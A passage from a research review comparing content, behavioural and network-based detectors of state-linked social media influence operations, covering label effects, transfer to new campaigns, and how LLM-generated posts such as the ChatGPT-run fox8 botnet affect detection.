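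| Cuba | 19,822 | 2.3% | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Russia | 666 | 38.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Venezuela | 4,980 | 10.6% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Iran | 12,977 | 32.2% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| China | 22,694 | 3.3% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The text classifier beat the unsupervised network on four of the six sets and by 0.11 on average, so the common claim that content classifiers find more holds in this test. But giving the network labels raised its average by 0.13, slightly more than the gap. When both used labels, each won on three sets. The labels therefore explain the text classifier's higher average better than the content does.

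The gap was largest for Cuba, where operation accounts were rarest. Nearly all the accounts there were ordinary, so even a weak detector has an F1 close to 1 on them. A macro-F1 of 0.58 therefore implies an F1 of only about 0.2 on the operation's accounts, while the text classifier's 0.90 implies about 0.8.

Several features of the test limit what we can conclude from it. The text classifier might have done better with more than five tweets per account. The network draws on content as well as behaviour, because its five co-actions include similar text and shared hashtags, and it may have performed better because the operation accounts had longer histories. Minici and colleagues split the accounts at random, so the supervised methods only had to find more members of known operations.

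Text and network evidence worked best together. Minici and colleagues' own system starts with an embedding of an account's posts and a measure of how many ties the account has, and learns how much weight to give each. A graph neural network then adjusts the description of each account using the descriptions of the accounts it is tied to. This system averaged 0.96 and scored highest on all six sets. A simpler system that just joined the two kinds of evidence averaged 0.89, and its scores for Cuba and China varied widely from run to run.

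### What labels add to the same evidence

Smith and colleagues, at Clemson University, set out to find operations where an analyst has only the public posts on one topic and does not know who is behind them. Their model looks for accounts that look suspicious and also push the same hashtags:

1. It checks each account for five warning signs. These are an unverified profile without a description, an unverified profile with fewer than 100 tweets, a tweet that several accounts have copied, an unusual posting app, and an average of more than 100 tweets a day.
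2. It finds hashtags whose users show a warning sign unusually often and keeps the 40 most suspicious. A hashtag with 100 such users out of 200 ranks above one with 1 out of 2, because a share based on two people could easily be luck.
3. It assumes that one large group of accounts behaves like the average and that three small groups may behave differently. It then estimates how likely each account is to belong to one of the small groups.

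The last step applies Bayes' theorem:

probability that an account belongs to a group ∝ (probability of its signs and hashtags in that group) × (the group's share of all accounts)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the model scales the results so that each account's probabilities add up to 1. The model has to estimate the groups' habits and sizes while sorting the accounts, because no labels show which accounts are part of an operation.

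One warning sign and one hashtag would not be enough to identify an operation's accounts. Among accounts tweeting about Xinjiang, 98% of those in one Chinese operation had no profile description, compared with 21% of the others. The hashtag #xinjiang was used by 93% of the operation's accounts and 12% of the others. If the two signs were independent among ordinary users, about 11,000 of the 450,000 accounts collected would show both by chance, compared with about 1,100 from the operation. The model needs the remaining signs and hashtags to separate the two groups.

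Smith and colleagues tested the model on four topics. For each, they combined public tweets that matched certain keywords and dates with the matching tweets from operations in Twitter's archive. They then refitted the model with the labels supplied. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| | Xinjiang, 2021 | Hong Kong, 2020 | Biden and Trump, 2020 | Black Lives Matter, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
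| Country behind the operation | China | China | Iran | Russia |
| Accounts collected | 450,000 | 970,000 | 110,000 | 69,800 |
| Operation accounts | About 1,300 | About 2,100 | 59 | 121 |
| Random guessing | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Warning signs only | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Suspicious hashtags only | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Both, without labels | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
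| Both, with labels | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the two Chinese topics, labels added only 0.06 and 0.04, so an analyst with no examples of these operations could have found them almost as well as one with the full list. Labels mattered much more on the other two topics, especially Black Lives Matter. Smith and colleagues suggest that those collections were too small, that the warning signs suited them badly or that the model's assumptions about the operations were wrong. Used alone, the warning signs found almost nothing on those topics, which supports the second explanation.

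The version with labels learned from the labels of the same accounts it was scored on, so its score is an upper limit that no investigator could reach. Labels would probably help less in practice than the table suggests. But the limit applies only to this model and the evidence it used. A classifier trained on the full text of the tweets might do better, and Smith and colleagues did not test one.

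Labels also helped when Luceri and colleagues tested their fused network with and without them, so the benefit is not peculiar to this model.

The best unsupervised score on Black Lives Matter, 0.13, is 76 times better than chance, but it means that an analyst working down the list would on average have found about one operation account in every eight checked. The score may also be too high, because the data leave out some of the accounts most likely to cause false alarms. Smith and colleagues could collect only ordinary tweets that were still online, and for Black Lives Matter they did so in 2023, seven years after people had posted them. By then Twitter had probably suspended many of the spammers in the original conversation. An undiscovered operation among the remaining accounts would make the score too low, because its accounts would be counted as false alarms.

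The model's results also varied substantially between runs. Smith and colleagues therefore fitted it 20 times on three of the topics and 40 times on Black Lives Matter, and averaged each account's probabilities. An analyst can do this without labels, though it multiplies the computing. In one run on the Xinjiang data, the model put the two Chinese operations in separate groups and identified all 89 accounts in the smaller operation with no false positives. But the researchers picked that run because it matched the known operations, and an analyst without labels would not know which run to trust.

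The claim that the method still works when operation accounts are extremely rare rests partly on a weaker test, which ran a simplified model with one warning sign and one hashtag on 25,000 accounts and varied the operation's share. The model kept giving the operation's accounts a high probability of guilt, so it did not miss them. But the test does not show how many ordinary accounts the model would also have flagged as the operation shrank.

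The journal version, *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), adds a comparison with two existing unsupervised methods and reports that the new model did much better than both on all four topics. This also weakens the common claim that content classifiers find more, because an unsupervised method can do badly for reasons other than the lack of labels.

### With labels, is content or behaviour better?

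Ezzeddine and colleagues found that content-based detection clearly performed better. They studied 342 accounts that the US Congress had tied to the Internet Research Agency and 1,981 ordinary accounts, all of which had posted about the 2016 election. Their own method ignored words and used the sequence of each account's actions, such as tweeting, retweeting or replying, and the reactions it received. They trained a neural network to distinguish 200-step stretches of troll activity from those of ordinary users. An account's "Troll Score" was the share of its stretches that the network classified as a troll's.

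This method had an AUC of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.90 on whole accounts. The paper also reports an AUC of about 0.99, but only for single stretches of activity. Two earlier language-based methods had AUCs above 0.99 on whole accounts and F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99.

Ezzeddine and colleagues think that the language methods detected the mistakes of Russian speakers writing in English. If so, the methods may have detected the writers' first language more than deception, and they might do worse on an operation that hires native speakers. One of the two methods also used profile descriptions and the mix of languages an account posted in, so its success cannot be attributed to the wording of posts alone.

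On Reddit, Schneider and colleagues found the reverse when they compared classifiers trained on text embeddings with classifiers trained on a "policy", their term for a summary of what an account tends to do in each situation. For example, an account that has just received a reply might answer it, start a new thread or do nothing. The simplest policy counts how often the account made each choice. A more complex one is a model trained to imitate the account.

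| Actions available per account | Best behavioural classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| First 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| All | 0.95 | 0.91 |

These are median macro-F1 scores. Behaviour had its largest advantage at the start, when accounts had written little for a text classifier to use. According to Schneider and colleagues, the Russian accounts often began with several new threads in quick succession, while new ordinary users more often began by replying to others. Later, the Russian accounts posted again within a minute 25% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary users, and were more than three times as likely to stay silent for over 72 hours.

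The gap of about 0.04 with full histories is smaller than it looks. The sample had only 99 operation accounts, so both classifiers' scores on ordinary accounts must have been very close to 1. The behavioural classifier's F1 on the operation's accounts would then have been about 0.90, and the text classifier's about 0.83. If neither had flagged any ordinary users, the behavioural classifier would have found about 11 more operation accounts than the text classifier.

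All 99 accounts came from one campaign with a distinctive style. Fifty mainly started threads and 31 mainly posted top-level comments, while only 18 behaved much like ordinary users. An operation that told its staff to join existing conversations might be much harder to find by behaviour. Schneider and colleagues tested their method against disguise by replacing some of each account's actions with random ones. Replacing a tenth lowered the simplest version's score by only 0.01, and all the behavioural versions stayed above 0.80 when half the actions were random. But an operator trying to pass as genuine would copy ordinary users instead of acting at random.

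Ezzeddine and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues both studied Russia's Internet Research Agency, but their results do not contradict each other, because they used different platforms, accounts and ways of analysing text. Minici and colleagues tested a broader group of six datasets, and neither content nor behaviour was consistently better evidence when both had labelled data. None of these studies shows that one kind of evidence is always better.

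### Without labels, is content or behaviour better?

Liu and colleagues compared posting times with a language model's judgements on the same accounts, using no labels for either. Their system learns the usual rhythm of posting from all the accounts in a campaign's data, then looks for accounts that depart from it. It relies on operation accounts being rare enough not to define what counts as usual. The timing score for an account is:

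surprise = −(1 / number of posts) × log(probability of its posting times)

The more unusual the timing, the higher the score. The system then asks the language model gpt-oss-120B to judge the account's whole timeline five times. It converts the answers into an average, T, which is higher when the model suspects an operation. It combines the two as follows:

final score = e^surprise × e^(T/β)

The setting β controls how much the language model affects an account's score. With β at 0.5, the value the researchers used, raising T from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the score by about 2.2. With β at 0.3, the same change multiplies it by about 3.8.

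The table gives the areas under the precision-recall curve for each part of the system.

| Campaign | Random guessing | Posting times only | Language model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| UAE | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Iran | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Russia | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Detection based on posting times outperformed the language model on every campaign, and combining the two worked better than either alone. On the Chinese campaign, the combined system had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.47. In a test set of about 54 operation accounts and 2,800 controls, it would have found about 25 of the operation accounts and wrongly flagged about five controls. That is a good result for a method that learns without labels, although choosing the cut-off required labelled accounts.

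Timing may be less useful than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues limited each operation account to 100 posts a day to make it resemble the controls, but the operation accounts still had about 410 posts each and the controls about 65. The score is divided by the number of posts, so accounts do not score higher just for posting more. But gaps and bursts caused by the data collection could still look like signs of an operation. The language model was given the same uneven timelines and gained little from them.

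In Smith and colleagues' tests, whether content or behaviour worked better depended on the topic. Warning signs alone did better than hashtags on Xinjiang and tied with them on Hong Kong. Hashtags did far better on the other two topics, where the signs were almost useless. This comparison separates content from behaviour less cleanly than the one by Liu and colleagues, because Smith and colleagues used the warning signs to choose the hashtags, and one of the signs, copied text, is itself content. When the model used the most popular hashtags instead of the suspicious ones, its score on Xinjiang fell from 0.90 to 0.015, so content helped only when something else had identified the right content to use.

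### Which unsupervised method?

A content classifier can look impressive because it is compared with a weak unsupervised method, such as one based on shared retweets. When Iannucci and colleagues ranked 20 unsupervised methods, shared retweets came last and identical hashtag sequences, another standard signal, came eighteenth. They did not include a content classifier, so their ranking cannot show whether one would have beaten the best unsupervised method.

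The data can also make a good method look bad. BLOC, which writes each account's actions as a string of symbols and compares the strings, came seventh in that ranking. In Liu and colleagues' test it averaged 0.18, below random guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that their data lacked details BLOC needs, such as whom a post addressed and whether it contained a picture, so most accounts became a string of one repeated symbol.

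Another of the paper's comparison methods sorted accounts into two groups by timing and treated the smaller group as the operation. It scored 0.82 on Egypt, ahead of the paper's own system, but 0.08 on Russia, and its results on China varied widely from run to run. A test on only one campaign could therefore have made the method look strong or nearly useless, depending on the campaign.

### No comparison at a platform's base rate

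The common claim is also about whole platforms, where operation accounts are much rarer than in most tests. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2021) calculated that the 50,230 operation accounts Twitter had identified by then were about 0.02% of its 330 million monthly users. The true share could be higher, because Twitter may have missed many accounts, or lower at any given time, because the list covers several years.

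In Minici and colleagues' datasets, operation accounts made up 2.3% to 38.4% of the total, more than a hundred times that level. Smith, Ehrett and Warren note that the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues had between two and 25 ordinary examples for every one from an operation. One of the language methods that Ezzeddine and colleagues tested came from a study with about one troll per thousand accounts, which is closer to reality. But these trolls were so active that they wrote about one tweet for every 12 by ordinary users, and the study did not compare its method with a coordination network.

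The ranking of two detectors can reverse as operations become rarer. Suppose detector A finds 90% of operation accounts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, while detector B finds 60% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

| Share of accounts in the operation | F1 of detector A | F1 of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.02% | 0.03 | 0.57 |

A researcher testing on the first sample would choose A, but B would be far more useful on a platform like the second. Nobody knows whether a content classifier is more like A or B. Coordination networks can be made strict, since Luceri and colleagues found a cut-off that gave their unsupervised network a precision above 99%. But they used labelled accounts to find that cut-off, and operation accounts made up a much larger share of their samples than they do of a platform.

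No published study appears to have run a trained content classifier and a coordination network on the same data at a realistic base rate. Smith, Ehrett and Warren's four topics, where operations made up 0.05% to 0.3% of accounts, come closest to the right conditions and would suit such a comparison. A researcher could train one classifier on the text of known operations and another on their behaviour, then build a coordination network from the same tweets without labels. Each method would rank every account, and the areas under their precision-recall curves could be compared directly. To keep the test fair, the training examples would have to come from operations outside the four topics.

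So far, the evidence supports only the claim that a content classifier trained on part of an operation will usually find more of the remaining accounts than unsupervised network analysis will, at least in samples where operation accounts are fairly common. A behavioural classifier trained on the same labels may do just as well. An investigator with labels should use both content and behaviour, since combining them worked best in every study that tested a combination properly. An investigator without labels cannot train a content classifier, but Smith, Ehrett and Warren's results on the Chinese operations suggest that unsupervised detection can be good enough to guide a manual investigation.

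## Do detectors trained on known operations catch new ones?

An investigator facing a new operation has labelled accounts only from operations that platforms have already caught. A detector trained on those accounts can find the new operation only if some of the patterns it learned also appear there. Most published scores for supervised detectors don't measure how well they find new operations, which matter most to platforms, because researchers train and test on accounts from the same operation.

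Researchers call this transfer, and they test four kinds:

- **Other accounts of the same operation.** A platform has caught 300 accounts and wants the 50 it missed.
- **A later period.** The same operators carry on with new topics and perhaps new tactics.
- **Another country's operation.** The staff, the language and the aims all change.
- **Another platform.** The operators may be the same, but people use Reddit differently from Twitter.

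### New accounts and later activity

Detectors usually find other accounts of the same operation most easily. Schneider and colleagues cite TrollMagnifier, a program that starts from known Russian accounts on Reddit and looks for others that behave like them. Its F1 was 0.98.

Hijacked accounts are harder to detect because part of their history is genuine. Schneider and colleagues generated artificial histories in which a real owner performed the first actions and a troll the rest. When the owner performed a tenth of the actions, a behavioural classifier had an F1 of 0.90 and a text classifier 0.88. When the owner performed half, the scores were 0.86 and 0.87, and the behavioural results varied much more.

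Vargas and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on known operations could detect their later activity. For each community of accounts, they built six coordination networks. One recorded members retweeting each other. The other five connected members who, within a minute of each other, had posted the same text, retweeted the same account, used the same hashtag, mentioned the same user or shared the same link. They took seven measurements of each network, such as the number of ties and the size of the largest connected group, which gave 42 numbers per community. They trained a random forest on 60 days of these numbers and tested it on the following week. Its F1 was 0.98 on operations and ordinary communities whose earlier activity was in the training data.

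Over months rather than a week, though, the words and links that reveal an operation change, and so do posting habits. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) followed the Chinese accounts in Twitter's archive over several years. Up to 2017, a typical account published 55% of its posts in its six busiest hours of the day. In 2019 the figure was 99%. Most accounts active in both 2017 and 2019 had also concentrated their posts in fewer hours, so new accounts do not explain the whole change.

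### Another country's operation

Vargas and colleagues then tested the same classifier on a campaign that was not in its training data. Its F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Recall was still 0.88, but precision dropped to 0.60, so most of the decline came from false positives. About a third of the test cases were operations, so flagging every case would have given an F1 of about 0.5.

One reason is that campaigns coordinate in different ways. A Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then stopped and relied on shared links and hashtags, while a Turkish one used a steady mix of tactics. In a plot of the measurements, the campaigns formed largely separate clusters.

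The classifier also had to judge unfamiliar genuine users, because the study had only four ordinary communities and each test held one of them out of training. If that community was the US Congress, the classifier had no training examples of legitimate politicians promoting one another's posts. Some of the lost precision may come from this shortage of ordinary examples, which a platform could easily fix.

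In *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson tried to keep a detector from relying on features peculiar to its training campaigns. They started with web domains, discarding those whose ratio of operation use to ordinary use was above a limit. Limits of about 0.5 worked best, leaving only sites that ordinary users shared at least about twice as heavily as the operation did. Any sensible limit removes sites such as riafan.ru and tel-avivtimes.com, which operation accounts shared at least 10,000 times as often as ordinary users did.

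They treated timing in a similar way. Platforms already catch accounts that share a link within a minute of each other, so a careful operator will wait longer. The researchers therefore connected accounts that had shared several of the same links up to 100 minutes apart, and gave a one-minute gap no more weight than a longer one. The detector combined each account's position in this network with the domains that remained.

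The experiment used an earlier and a later campaign from each of Russia, China and Iran. For each country, one detector was trained on that country's earlier campaign and another on the earlier campaigns from the other two. Both were then tested on finding the accounts in the country's later campaign. The scores are F1 for a simple neural network.

| Campaign to find | Trained on the same country | Trained on the other two countries |
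|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| China, 2020 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Iran, 2021 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Detectors trained on operations from other countries did nearly as well as those trained on operations from the same country, and for China they did better. The Chinese training set had only 377 operation accounts, against 4,826 from Russia and Iran together, so the larger number of foreign examples may have made up for their different origin.

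A random forest given the same task averaged 0.98 on unseen accounts from its own training campaigns, the best result of any model. Its average fell to 0.87 on later campaigns from the same country and to 0.81 when it was trained on campaigns from other countries. A researcher who chose a model by its score on familiar campaigns would have picked the random forest, even though it transferred worse than the neural network.

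These are the most encouraging transfer results so far, but the test was easier than real conditions. Gabriel and his co-authors excluded quiet accounts by keeping only operation accounts that had posted at least 300 tweets and 200 links over at least three months and had shared some of the same links as other accounts. Operation accounts made up about half the data. The ordinary accounts came from a single pool, mostly the control groups of Alizadeh and of Vargas, so the detector was not tested on the unfamiliar genuine communities that had caused so many false positives for Vargas and colleagues.

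### Few labels or none from the new campaign

Minici and colleagues ran a similar test on IOHunter, their system that combines an account's text with its place in a coordination network. They trained it on five of their six sets of campaigns and tested it on the sixth. In a second version, they also gave it 0.1% of the sixth set's labels. The table compares IOHunter's macro-F1 scores with those of the unsupervised network from the same study.

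| Campaigns to find | Unsupervised network | IOHunter, trained on the other five sets | The same, plus 0.1% of the labels | IOHunter, trained on this set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Cuba | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Venezuela | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Iran | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| China | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
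| Average | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

When IOHunter had no labels from the campaign it was looking for, its score fell by 0.17 on average. IOHunter still beat the unsupervised network on average, but only because of its results on Cuba and Iran. On the other four datasets the network did better, slightly on some and clearly on others. The unsupervised scores may also depend partly on labels, since Luceri and colleagues tuned that method on labelled accounts.

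Adding a few labeled accounts helped on every set. For China, 0.1% of the training accounts is about 14, and a random draw of 14 would on average contain fewer than one operation account, so even a few accounts, most of them ordinary, were useful. Training on only those few accounts, without the other countries, gave an average score of 0.75.

All six sets come from the collection that Seckin and colleagues built, so operation accounts have longer histories than controls in all of them. A detector that learned this difference would transfer well from Cuba to Venezuela without learning anything about deception.

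Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, reduced this problem by matching controls to operations on topic and volume of activity. They trained on 12 Twitter campaigns and held out eight later ones. The table gives macro-F1 for six published detectors on samples in which half the accounts belonged to an operation.

| Detector | What it uses | Campaigns seen in training | Known sponsor, later campaign | New sponsor | New sponsor, later period |
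|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Summary of each account's behaviour | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT | Text of each account's posts | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Propagation network | How posts spread | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| MetaTroll | Text, adapted to each campaign | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Fused network | Several kinds of co-action | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter | Text and network | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

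The six detectors' scores differed by at most 0.09 on familiar campaigns but by up to 0.35 on a new sponsor. On the new sponsor, the text classifier did about as well as random guessing, and the random forest did worse. A detector that flagged nobody would score 0.33 on these samples, so the random forest, at 0.37, was probably giving nearly every account the same label.

The two detectors that compare accounts with one another transferred best. Behavioural evidence alone does not explain this, because the random forest used behaviour and did worst. The advantage seems to come from looking at groups, perhaps because most operations have to repeat themselves across accounts, whatever their message.

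Tian and Rizoiu were promoting a rival system, so they had less reason to get the best out of the other six. This is less of a concern for two results from a plain version of their own detector. Training it on 12 campaigns instead of one barely changed its score on familiar campaigns but raised its score on a new sponsor from 0.43 to 0.62. Varied training data therefore matters, even when a test on familiar campaigns doesn't show it. Leaving the year before the test campaigns out of the training data lowered the detector's score on 2021 activity from 0.74 to 0.55.

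The same detector did poorly on accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. When Tian and Rizoiu allowed it to flag 10% of ordinary accounts, it found only 42% of the GRU's. The operators had posted 87% of their tweets through Twitter's own website or web app, and only 14% were retweets, so a detector that had learned to recognise mass retweeting found few of the signs it relied on.

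### Another platform

Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on Twitter accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, using no Reddit labels, and tested them on 96 of the agency's Reddit accounts. They measured performance by AUC.

Text classifiers that scored about 0.98 or 0.99 within one platform fell to 0.76 to 0.81 on Reddit. A rebuilt version of Alizadeh and colleagues' classifier reached 0.74. A detector that used only the timing of posts and whether each was an original, a reply or a repost scored 0.94.

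Most of that came from the time of day. On both platforms, the agency's accounts posted mainly during Moscow office hours, while ordinary users posted at more varied times. Other habits did not carry over. The agency's accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less on Reddit, so ranking Reddit accounts by posts per day put them in nearly the reverse order (AUC 0.125).

Tian and Rizoiu found that a timing detector trained on Iranian accounts also recognised the Russian ones on Reddit, with an AUC of 0.79 or 0.88 depending on the model. The two operations' working hours overlap. A detector trained on Venezuelan accounts scored between 0.38 and 0.56. The timing detector thus recognises people who post during office hours in a particular region, whoever employs them. The ordinary Twitter users in the study were mostly Western, so the results don't show how often it would flag a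 genuine user who posts from work in Moscow.

The cut-off score for flagging accounts also failed to transfer from Reddit to Twitter. On Reddit, a cut-off that flagged 5% of ordinary users caught 68% of the Russian accounts with one model and 43% with another. A cut-off chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary accounts on Twitter. Even on Reddit, if one account in a thousand belonged to an operation, only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be operation accounts. A platform could avoid the transfer problem without labels by ranking its accounts and checking as many from the top as its analysts have time for. This would not solve the problem of false positives when operation accounts are rare.

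The test covers only one operation. Reddit had named 944 suspected accounts, but the researchers could recover activity for only 146, so the 96 they tested may not be typical.

### Storm-1516: a story with few accounts behind it

All these detectors assume that an operation runs enough accounts to show repeated patterns. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes an operation that may not need that many. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found four false stories about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania that spread on X between 30 July and 17 August 2026. Accounts that researchers had already tied to Storm-1516, a Russian operation publicly attributed to the GRU, started the stories or joined in spreading them. They copied the websites and logos of reputable news outlets so that the stories appeared to come from sources readers trusted. The three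 early posts that DFRLab reproduces came from two accounts.

A coordination network would have trouble with this. Two accounts are too few to form a suspicious group, and if the story succeeds, most of the accounts sharing the link will belong to people who believed it, so the network would show the operation's audience. A classifier trained on the wording of earlier stories would also have trouble, because each story is new and the writing imitates ordinary journalism.

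Technical links connect Storm-1516 to Project Lakhta, a larger Russian effort under the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was also behind the Internet Research Agency. A detector trained on the agency's thousands of Twitter trolls might still have learned the wrong kind of activity to catch Storm-1516. This is an inference, because the labelled campaigns in the transfer studies date from 2021 or earlier and do not include it.

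DFRLab recognised the accounts and the habit of cloning news sites from earlier operations, as Storm-1516 had already targeted elections in the United States, Germany, France, Moldova and Armenia. A program could do part of this work, for example by looking for new web addresses that imitate those of newspapers, but it would have to examine websites more than accounts.

### Starting without an example

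Unsupervised methods need no earlier examples, so their advantage is clearest when an operation is new in language, topic and tactics but still uses many accounts. Two results support this. The plain network beat the transferred IOHunter on four datasets, and Smith and colleagues found Chinese operations without using labels.

Unsupervised methods can also fail to transfer, because someone has to choose which signs count as suspicious. The signs Smith and colleagues chose suited the Chinese operations but not the Iranian and Russian ones. Combining several kinds of co-action, as Luceri and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

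Mixed systems use labels where available and otherwise compare accounts with one another. *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks* (2020) describes one that combines text analysis, machine learning and network analysis, then estimates how much each account contributed to spreading a narrative. Smith and colleagues suggest giving their unsupervised model the results of supervised work on related campaigns and letting analysts add their own warning signs.

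Tian and Rizoiu propose a measure that could help platforms judge in advance whether an old detector is likely to work on a new group. It measures how differently two groups post, based on the emotion, type and timing of their posts, and needs no labels. Detectors trained on one group tended to do worse on groups that posted more differently, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between distance and performance. That correlation is too weak to predict how well a detector will score on a given group, but a platform could use the measure to decide which groups to have people check first.

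The IOHunter results suggest that an investigation could combine the methods. An unsupervised search could find a suspicious group, analysts could confirm a few of its accounts, and a classifier already trained on older operations could be adjusted to those accounts to find the rest. Minici and colleagues improved detection with only 0.1% of the labels, but they chose those examples at random from a finished list. An investigator's first confirmed accounts would probably be the most conspicuous ones, and a classifier adjusted to them might miss the quieter ones.

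## What changes when language models write the posts?

Most published test scores for detectors come from campaigns that ended by 2021, before ChatGPT made fluent text easy to produce. The operators wrote their posts by hand, copied them or filled in templates, and classifiers learned to recognize the traces these methods left. A language model can now write each account's posts separately, in a language the operators barely speak.

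### Which signals weaken and which remain

Generated text most weakens searches for copied wording. If 50 accounts post the same slogan, a program that looks for identical text will connect all 1,225 pairs of accounts, but it will connect none if a model words each post differently. Text embeddings may still group the 50 posts together, but the group will also include posts from everyone who sincerely makes the same point. If 4,950 genuine users each write one such post, only 1% of the group belongs to the operation.

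Language mistakes are also becoming less useful for detection. Ezzeddine and colleagues suspected that the most accurate methods in their comparison recognised Russian speakers writing in English. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts used to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The operators had asked ChatGPT to remove features of their writing that might reveal they were Russian.

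| Signal | Effect of having a model write the posts |
|---|---|
| Identical or nearly identical text | Weakens, because each account can post its own wording |
| Mistakes typical of a foreign writer | Weaken, because the model writes fluently |
| A small stock of phrases | Weakens, although a model that gets the same instructions many times may repeat phrases of its own |
| The message | Remains, but sincere supporters share it |
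| Links, hashtags and people targeted | Remain if the operation has a site to promote or somebody to attack |
| Accounts that follow and reply to one another | Remain as long as the accounts boost one another |
| Posting times | Remain, unless software also decides when to post and varies the times |
| Devices, IP addresses and domain names | Remain, though outsiders see few of them |

Better writing does not hide an operation's infrastructure. The Justice Department (2024) announced in July that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used to build an AI-enhanced bot farm.

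### A bot network that ran on ChatGPT

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied an AI-powered botnet on Twitter. They found it by looking for the standard message ChatGPT sometimes gives when it refuses a request, which a careless operator may post automatically. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. When they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

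Many of the others linked to the same three websites, one of them named fox8.news to resemble a real broadcaster. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three and named the network fox8. It mainly promoted cryptocurrencies, so it was a spam network and not an influence operation, but an influence operation could use the same methods.

Each account looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and the accounts averaged 74 followers and about 150 tweets, a mix of original posts, replies and retweets. Many had posted selfies stolen from other sites. Botometer, which Yang and Menczer's research centre runs, flagged almost none of them as bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed.

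The accounts were easier to recognise as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas real users' follower counts vary widely. Yang and Menczer found that a fox8 account had a 0.2% chance of having replied to any particular other fox8 account, compared with 0.016% among the other 7,972 accounts that had posted the telltale phrase. The three websites shared an IP address and had domains registered within two days of one another.

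Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination patterns can reveal such a network, but they did not test whether an unsupervised method would have found the accounts without the initial clue. The accounts share links partly because of how they were selected, since an account had to link to one of the three sites to enter the sample. Only about 3% of the accounts' tweets contained such a link, or four or five for an account with 150 tweets, which is little evidence for building a coordination network.

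### Why detecting AI text is not enough

Yang and Menczer also tested two programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets whose text identified ChatGPT as the writer. OpenAI's classifier gave those tweets high scores, but its scores for the network's other tweets covered the whole range.

Averaging the OpenAI scores over each account worked better. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bots averaged 57.7 and a set of 1,140 human accounts averaged 48.6. A cut-off of 52.7 gave an F1 of 0.84. The humans' averages varied much more than the bots' (standard deviations of 9.7 and 2.6). If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the cut-off would catch about 97% of the bots but also flag about a third of the humans. The F1 is high because half the accounts in the test were bots. If one account in 100 were a bot, fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts would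 be bots.

Yang and Menczer confirmed the problem in a field test, where they applied the cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts and flagged 815, or 41%. They then inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the 250 had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60.

More text per account would help, up to a point. Yang and Menczer cite a theoretical result that detection remains possible as long as generated and human text differ, but needs more text as the difference shrinks. A simple version of the reasoning, for scores averaged over many posts, is:

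posts needed ∝ (variation between posts / average difference between human and generated posts)²

If a better model halves the difference between its posts and human posts, the detector needs four times as many posts to tell them apart. Accounts that post as little as those Linvill traced to X's bot farm write far too little for this approach.

Both programs date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect program would show only that a model had written the text. Genuine users also post generated text, as most of the 100 accounts checked by hand did. A person writing in a second language may use a model for the same reason that a Russian operator does.

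Newer bot detectors, such as the one by Qiao and colleagues, can learn to recognise the fox8 accounts. The method may work less well than that result suggests, because the human tweets in the dataset were written years before ChatGPT existed and the bots' tweets come from around 2023. A detector could partly be telling older tweets from newer ones.

### The operations OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

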